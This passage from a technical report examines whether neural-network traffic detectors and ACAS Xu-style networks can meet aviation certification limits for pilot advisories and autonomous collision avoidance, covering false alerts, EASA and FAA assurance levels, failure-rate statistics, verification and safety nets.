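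The FAA's limit for equipment faults in terminal airspace allows ten false RAs in about 100,000 flight hours. Here, ten occurred within a week because one outside source affected many aircraft. A failure rate calculated for each aircraft separately would not predict such a cluster. If every aircraft near an airport manoeuvred automatically, similar interference could make several move at once.

The height limits probably prevented a worse outcome. From 1,200 feet, an aircraft obeying a command to descend at 1,500 feet per minute would take eight seconds to reach 1,000 feet, where TCAS II stops issuing such commands. The same limits that had kept a crew from receiving a command they needed in January protected crews from false commands during the last part of the approach in March.

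Airlines train crews to obey an RA at once, so the Airbus autopilot that flies RAs would have made much the same manoeuvres.

### How a false detection becomes harm

If the network mistakes a bird for an aircraft in several images in a row, the tracker may confirm a false track and an autonomous aircraft may manoeuvre to avoid it. That manoeuvre can do harm in several ways.

Sudden acceleration can injure people in the cabin. Passengers not wearing seat belts rise from their seats if the aircraft accelerates downwards at more than 1 g. At 0.25 g they only feel lighter, though a person standing with a trolley may still stumble.

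Designers can protect people in the cabin by using a gentler manoeuvre, with little loss of height, provided that it starts in time. An aircraft accelerating at 0.25 g reaches a climb of 1,500 feet per minute in 3.1 seconds. One accelerating at 0.15 g takes 5.2 seconds and then stays only about 26 feet lower.

An avoidance manoeuvre can also take the aircraft towards the ground or too close to its stalling speed. When the FAA evaluates whether an aircraft can follow TCAS II commands, it includes climbs that slow the aircraft almost to a stall warning. TCAS II withholds commands to climb when the aircraft lacks the performance to follow them. An autonomous aircraft's computer would need similar limits, because a false track can appear at any weight, speed or height.

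Even in open sky, a false track can lead to a real conflict. In one of the FAA's test manoeuvres, the aircraft starts to climb three seconds after the command and continues at 1,500 feet per minute until 25 seconds after the command, gaining about 510 feet. If another aircraft is cruising 1,000 feet above, the climb removes about half the separation between them, and the other aircraft's TCAS may issue an RA, requiring its crew to respond to a climb caused by a false track.

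Most false tracks would do no harm, but there may be many of them. At one false alert in 20 hours, a catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would allow only one needless manoeuvre in 50 million to end in catastrophe. If engineers could show that one false track in 10,000 would lead to catastrophe, because it appeared at the wrong height and in the wrong direction, the detector could produce only one false track in 100,000 hours. That limit is about 50 times stricter than the one needed for nine in ten of a pilot's en-route alerts to be genuine.

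### Limits on automatic manoeuvres

The pilots' federation IFALPA set conditions for automatic collision avoidance in 2014 that address several of these routes to harm. The system should:

- not operate below 1,500 feet above the ground, to prevent nuisance manoeuvres during take-off and landing;
- warn the pilot before it changes the flight path;
- let the pilot disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre;
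- keep accelerations as low as it can while still resolving the conflict, to avoid injuries in the cabin;
- avoid straying further than necessary from the path that air traffic control has cleared;
- give way to more urgent warnings.

IFALPA's height limit is 1,500 feet, while TCAS II stops issuing RAs to a descending aircraft at 900 feet. Between those heights, the crew would still receive RAs but would have to fly them by hand during one of the busiest parts of the flight. Pilots evidently preferred that extra work to a needless automatic manoeuvre near the ground.

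An autonomous aircraft has no crew to take over below the height at which avoidance is switched off. If its designers switch it off below 1,500 feet, an air taxi that cruises at that height has no protection during its climb and descent. If they leave it on, they risk a false manoeuvre where there is least room to recover. Cima and colleagues chose 300 feet for their detector, which leaves far less of the flight unprotected but requires much greater confidence in the detections above that height. Prior warning and disengagement help only if a remote pilot is watching and the link is working.

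Experience with fighter aircraft shows that pilots will accept an automatic manoeuvre if it almost never interferes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot can override it. Its designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third.

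An automatic recovery is a nuisance if it begins before an alert pilot would have pulled up. In flight trials, pilots generally did not object to recoveries that began with about a second and a half or less left to act. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a pilot who has not responded is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted. The Air Force credits it with saving at least a dozen pilots.

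An airliner or air taxi cannot wait as long. From level flight, a 5 g pull raises an aircraft 300 feet in a little over two seconds, while an airliner that accelerates at 0.25 g into a climb of 1,500 feet per minute needs about 14 seconds. An aircraft that climbs this slowly must begin its manoeuvre while the other aircraft still has time to turn away, so more of its manoeuvres will prove needless. Auto GCAS also has an easier detection task because terrain is fixed and mapped, whereas a camera-based system must first establish whether there is anything to avoid.

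## Whether a neural network can meet the assurance each role demands

A camera-based system relies on a neural network to detect anything it must avoid. When no pilot takes part in the decision, the network's worst failures become more severe, so its developers must meet a stricter limit on the probability of those failures and usually a higher development assurance level (DAL). Both are harder to meet with a learned component than with conventional software. Regulators and industry have not yet agreed on a method for showing that a learned component meets the two highest levels, A and B.

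### Requirements that exist partly as data

In conventional avionics, engineers write down what the software must do, trace each part of the code to a requirement, and run tests until they have exercised all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe where this method fails. Nobody can write a complete rule for what a glider looks like against cloud, so developers collect labelled images. A training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels.

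The training images therefore partly define what the network must do, as a requirement would. If they include no gliders seen head-on, the effect is much like a missing requirement, but a reviewer would not find the gap by reading the specification. Engineers also cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. The usual measure of test coverage is not useful either, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test image can produce 100% coverage.

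EASA wants evidence that the data and tests cover all the conditions in which the system is meant to work. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing those conditions into small blocks and checking each one for enough data and stable behaviour. The number of blocks grows very quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions, such as distance, sun angle, haze and type of aircraft, with five bands each, give nearly ten million blocks.

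Errors can also arise when developers convert the network, which they train on powerful computers, to run on smaller avionics hardware. A slight numerical difference after conversion could lower the confidence value for a distant aircraft below the threshold for reporting it.

### How many failure-free hours would be enough

Suppose a failure occurs at a constant average rate of *λ* per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a limit, engineers must fly without a failure until that chance, calculated at the limit, has fallen to 5%:

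*T* = ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*

The table applies this to the limits for commuter aeroplanes. The fleet in the fourth column has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year. The last column uses 75 million hours a year, the figure Katz and colleagues give for all jet transport worldwide.

| Severity class | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet | Time for all jet transport |
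|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months | 1.5 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | 30 million | 30 years | 5 months |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | 3 billion | 3,000 years | 40 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the hazardous figure from 30 million to about 47 million hours.

Conventional software could not pass such a test either, so regulators rely on development assurance instead, as the FAA does for TCAS II. That is reasonable when reviewers can compare the code with its requirements. This comparison is less informative for a learned component, so the argument has to rely more on measured performance.

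When a working network fails to recognise aircraft, its misses are better measured per encounter than per flight hour. At one threat per 100 flight hours, the earlier calculation allowed one missed threat in 100,000 for a hazardous failure condition and one in 10 million for a catastrophic one. By the same formula, engineers would need about 300,000 encounters without a miss for the pilot's display and 30 million for the autonomous aircraft.

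Images are much easier to collect than encounters, but they are a poor substitute. A detector that examines the sky six times a second takes about 156 images during a 26-second approach, all of the same aircraft in the same light. If the network misses the aircraft in one image, it is likely to miss it in many of the others. Simulation could supply enough encounters if developers can show that the network makes the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones.

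### Learning assurance

EASA's method for learned components, learning assurance, requires developers to show through planned and systematic work that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new inputs. Cima and colleagues describe this work as a W-shaped process. Ordinary development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing, and the W inserts a second V for the data and the training.

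For a traffic detector, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers set the requirements, such as the distance at which the system must detect a glider in daylight.
2. They turn these into requirements for the data, then collect and label images and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the type of network and the measures of success before training begins.
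4. They train several versions and use the validation set to pick the best.
5. They evaluate that version on the test set, which they have kept out of the training, and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as well.
7. They verify independently that they used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

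The test set gives a reliable estimate of ordinary performance, but it can't establish very low failure rates. EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note that, according to EASA's own guidance, the bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. They cite work showing that learned systems can fit existing assurance processes up to level C in selected cases, such as recognising runway signs, but conclude that standard methods are insufficient for higher levels.

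### Daedalean's plan

Daedalean aimed to get level C approval in 2023 for traffic detection and visual landing guidance, both as aids to a pilot. It planned to upgrade to level B in 2024 so that the system could control the aircraft directly. Neither traffic product appears to have been approved yet.

The level B step was for emergency landing, which is easier to justify than traffic avoidance. An emergency landing system takes over when the pilot cannot fly, so even an imperfect one may be better than none. An autonomous avoidance system is active on every flight, and a false track can turn a safe flight into a dangerous one. On a commuter aeroplane, the catastrophic class that Cima and colleagues gave to such a failure would require level A, which is higher than any level in Daedalean's plan.

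Daedalean's early work with the FAA also concerned landing, and included flight tests of a neural network that guides light aircraft to a runway. One aim was to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA. Another was to assess the network as a backup to other navigation systems, a low-risk first use.

### How EASA's AI levels combine with severity

EASA classifies AI applications by how work is divided between people and the system. The roles in the last column below are the closest matches for collision avoidance.

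| EASA level | What the AI does | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Supports a person's information, analysis or decision | Pilot advisory |
| 2, human-AI teaming | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Automatic response |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Full autonomy |

A person can override the system at level 3A but not at level 3B. A drone whose remote supervisor can intervene might count as 3A, but it would operate as 3B while its control link is down.

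The AI level supplements the severity class. In comments published in *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation training article from Halldale, EASA explains that it first classifies a system by its authority and then adjusts the required assurance according to safety impact, as it does for any other system. Severity largely determines how rigorous the development must be, while the AI level affects which additional questions the developer must answer. In levels 1 and 2, for example, the system must give people enough information to understand and use its output. This matters more for a pilot's traffic display than for a fully autonomous aircraft, which needs much stronger evidence that its output is correct.

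Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA also limits the assurance level, and will at first accept only applications whose learned parts are below levels A and B. The developer can't avoid this limit by treating the network as a small part of a larger system, because the network must meet the full level assigned to it. The table shows how the limit affects each role, using the assurance levels given earlier for primary systems. It assumes that an unindicated loss with a threat present is hazardous in the advisory role and catastrophic under full autonomy, as in the assessment by Cima and colleagues.

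| Aircraft | Pilot advisory | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane up to 6,000 lb | C | C |
| Heavier aeroplane below commuter class | C | B |
| Commuter aeroplane, or vertical take-off aircraft in the Enhanced category | B | A |
| Other vertical take-off aircraft with at most one passenger | C | C |

On commuter aeroplanes, even the pilot's display needs an assurance level above the limit, unless the regulator accepts the detector as a secondary system and lowers its required level to C. If engineers rated the advisory failure catastrophic, based on the measured performance of pilots' lookout, both columns would be the same and the display would be as hard to approve as the autonomous system.

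The limit allows both roles on the lightest aircraft. The main regulatory obstacle to full autonomy there is the AI level, because EASA's published guidance covers only levels 1 and 2.

### The rules in late 2026

In 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, but it still has to connect them to the rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would do this in 2026, but EASA did not include one when it listed its AI work for a conference that September. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the current phase of rulemaking running until 2027.

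EASA confirmed to Halldale that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be. The framework also rules out systems that continue to learn in service, so developers must train any new version on the ground and introduce it through a controlled change. This suits a traffic detector, whose behaviour would otherwise drift from the version engineers tested.

EASA (2026) has begun to address full autonomy in the proposed third issue of its AI guidance, which was open for comment from June to 12 August. The draft adds level 3, which includes operations with a remote person or nobody present. It also adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI. EASA describes the draft as exploratory, so developers can use it to see what regulators may ask for, but it does not give them a settled route to approval.

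Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects level 3B in 2050. EASA's own comments in the article include no dates. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations at its current level of maturity.

The industry standard for learned systems is called ARP6983 by the standards body SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It follows the W-shaped process and links the training of a network to existing standards for software and hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition covers only levels C and D because the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

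SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for the European half of the committee, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning by mid-2027.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. For each novel system, it agrees with the applicant on the evidence required and records this in an issue paper. It wants to begin with uses where a failure would have minor consequences. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and restricts the first approvals to learned systems.

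In one such project, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network in a function that recommends a cruising altitude, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function needed only level D. The FAA approved an issue paper setting out how Collins could demonstrate compliance. This precedent is useful for a network that imitates a known calculation, since engineers can compare the two. It is less useful for a camera detector, because no calculation gives the correct answer for every image.

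The FAA thinks the draft joint standard pays too much attention to how developers work and too little to the finished network. It wants measurements such as the expected error, the confidence in each output, and how far the output changes when the input changes slightly. These would reveal a badly trained network that had passed every procedural check. But the testing problem returns at the error rates required for full autonomy, because a measured rate of one in 10,000 does little to show that a network meets a rate of one in 10 million. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

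### Design around the network

Developers can reduce the effect of a network's mistakes by surrounding it with other components. This can make the probability limits easier to meet and some errors less severe, but it does not lower the network's own assurance level.

The tracker filters out brief errors. Suppose the network reports a nonexistent aircraft in one of every 1,000 images. At six images a second, that makes about 22 false detections an hour. If the tracker requires a detection in the same place in three successive images, and the errors are independent, a false track appears about once in 46,000 hours. But real errors are often not independent. If one false detection in 100 comes from something that stays in view, such as a mark on the lens, the tracker will confirm it, and a false track will appear about every five hours.

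A monitor can check whether an image resembles those used in training. Cima and colleagues regard this as essential, because the network's measured performance applies only to similar inputs. When the monitor flags thick haze or an unfamiliar scene, it turns an unindicated failure into an indicated one. If a threat is present, an indicated failure is minor for the pilot's display but still hazardous for the autonomous aircraft.

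An autonomous aircraft can tolerate far fewer of these warnings than a pilot's display can. Suppose each warning disables the detector for six minutes and a threat appears once in 100 hours. A threat will then coincide with about one warning in 1,000. If no other sensor can find the threat, the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure allows only one warning in 10,000 flight hours. The reference value for a minor failure would allow the pilot's display one warning every hour, although a pilot would find that tiresome. Low sun alone would probably trigger the monitor more than once in 10,000 hours, so an autonomous aircraft needs another way to detect traffic.

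Such a monitor also cannot detect every mistake. A distant glider may fill only a few pixels of an otherwise ordinary picture of the sky. The network can miss it, and the monitor will not flag the image because it closely resembles the training data.

An independent sensor can catch some of these misses. If a camera's misses and a radar's misses were unrelated, each sensor could miss about one threat in 3,200 and the pair would together miss no more than one in 10 million. Engineers could support the rate for each sensor with roughly 9,500 encounters instead of 30 million. But it is difficult to prove that the misses are unrelated. A small glider, for example, might be hard to see and also reflect little radar energy. If one threat in 10 million escaped both sensors for such a reason, it would use up the whole allowance for misses.

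Conventional software can also restrict what the aircraft does with a detection. Engineers could write a simple rule, like the one in TCAS II, that forbids avoidance descents below a certain height, so that a false track can't send the aircraft into the ground. They could test this rule fully and develop it to level A without any learned component. A false track might then be classified as less severe, but the rule would also forbid a descent when it is the only way to avoid a real aircraft.

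### Networks that choose the manoeuvre

Some of the strongest results in neural-network verification concern collision avoidance, but they apply to networks that choose a manoeuvre after another system has measured the traffic. These networks take a few numbers as input, such as relative altitude, vertical speeds and time to closest approach. Engineers train them to reproduce a table like the one in ACAS X, so they know the intended answer for every entry.

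A detector has no comparable table. The number of possible images in one 512 by 512 pixel colour tile has about 1.9 million digits. Most would look like random noise, and nobody has a formula for picking out those that contain an aircraft.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained networks on simplified versions of ACAS X. Their vertical networks compressed a 1.22-gigabyte table to 103 kilobytes and chose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. To find out whether the other 5.1% mattered, they divided the possible encounters into small regions. For each region, a verification tool found every advisory the network could give. They then calculated everywhere the two aircraft could be a second later and repeated the process through the encounter. If none of those positions counted as a near mid-air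 collision, the network's advisories could not lead to one.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved both a vertical and a horizontal system safe in this way. A network can therefore differ from its table and still keep the aircraft apart. But the proof holds only while both aircraft stay within the assumed accelerations and turn rates. When they relaxed those bounds far enough, unsafe encounters became possible. In the vertical analysis, the other aircraft flew level throughout.

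The pilot's role affects whether such a proof applies. In the vertical model, an aircraft told to climb accelerates at at least about 0.26 g until it reaches the commanded speed. The method can include a delayed response, but many airline crews respond too weakly or not at all, and the model doesn't cover those cases. An autopilot is more predictable, so automating the manoeuvre makes this part of the assurance easier. Developers would still have to match the model to the autopilot, since the Airbus function uses only 0.15 to 0.25 g.

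A yes-or-no proof also fits poorly with aviation's probability limits, because it treats an outcome that might occur once in a trillion hours as unsafe. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) instead calculate an upper bound on the probability of a collision. They find the possible advisories in each region, assume the worst of them, and work backwards from the collision using the likelihood of each aircraft movement. The bound may be much higher than the true risk, and they lower it by using smaller regions where the advisory changes. Engineers could compare the bound with a limit such as 10⁻⁹ if they could also justify the probabilities assumed for pilots and traffic.

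Large networks remain hard to verify. Christensen and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early verification tool, proved ten properties of prototype ACAS Xu networks, but that the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. They also cite a comparison of later tools in which none could both reach an answer in every case and handle large problems.

### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues avoid the need for a perfect network by using a safety net, which combines the network with saved corrections. They compare the network with the original table at every entry and save the correct answer wherever the two disagree. In flight, the computer first looks for the current situation among the saved answers and uses the network only if it finds nothing.

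They built safety nets for updated versions of the same two simplified systems.

| System | Entries checked | Network correct | Corrections stored | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | About 7,500 | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | About 810,000 | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit in the 512 megabytes of memory in a current flight management computer, and each answers in well under a millisecond on a workstation. The assurance argument is simple because developers have checked every entry and don't need to estimate how the network will perform on unseen ones. If the network is poorly trained, the safety net has to be larger, but it is still correct.

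The guarantee of 100% correct answers applies only at the table's entries. For situations between entries, the computer rounds to the nearest entry, whereas the original systems interpolate between several. Near a boundary between "climb" and "descend", rounding could change the command. An earlier safety net covered continuous regions instead of single points, but its designers verified it only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

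The memory saving is also less impressive than it appears, because Christensen and colleagues compare their much simpler systems with an ACAS X table of at least 4 GiB. A plain list with one byte for the best advisory at each entry would take about 35 MiB for the vertical system and 2 MiB for the horizontal one, less than the safety nets. They estimate that denser storage would cut the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. Like the plain list, their networks discard the scores of the other advisories, which ACAS X uses to choose a manoeuvre when several aircraft are close. The full systems would have up to tens of thousands of times as many entries per network, and nobody has yet shown how large a safety net they would need.

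Even a perfect copy of the table depends on correct information about the traffic. Christensen and colleagues assume that every aircraft broadcasts its position and that a pilot checks whether an advisory is safe to follow. If an autonomous aircraft got its traffic data from a camera, the safety net would return the table's answer for a false track as reliably as for a real one.
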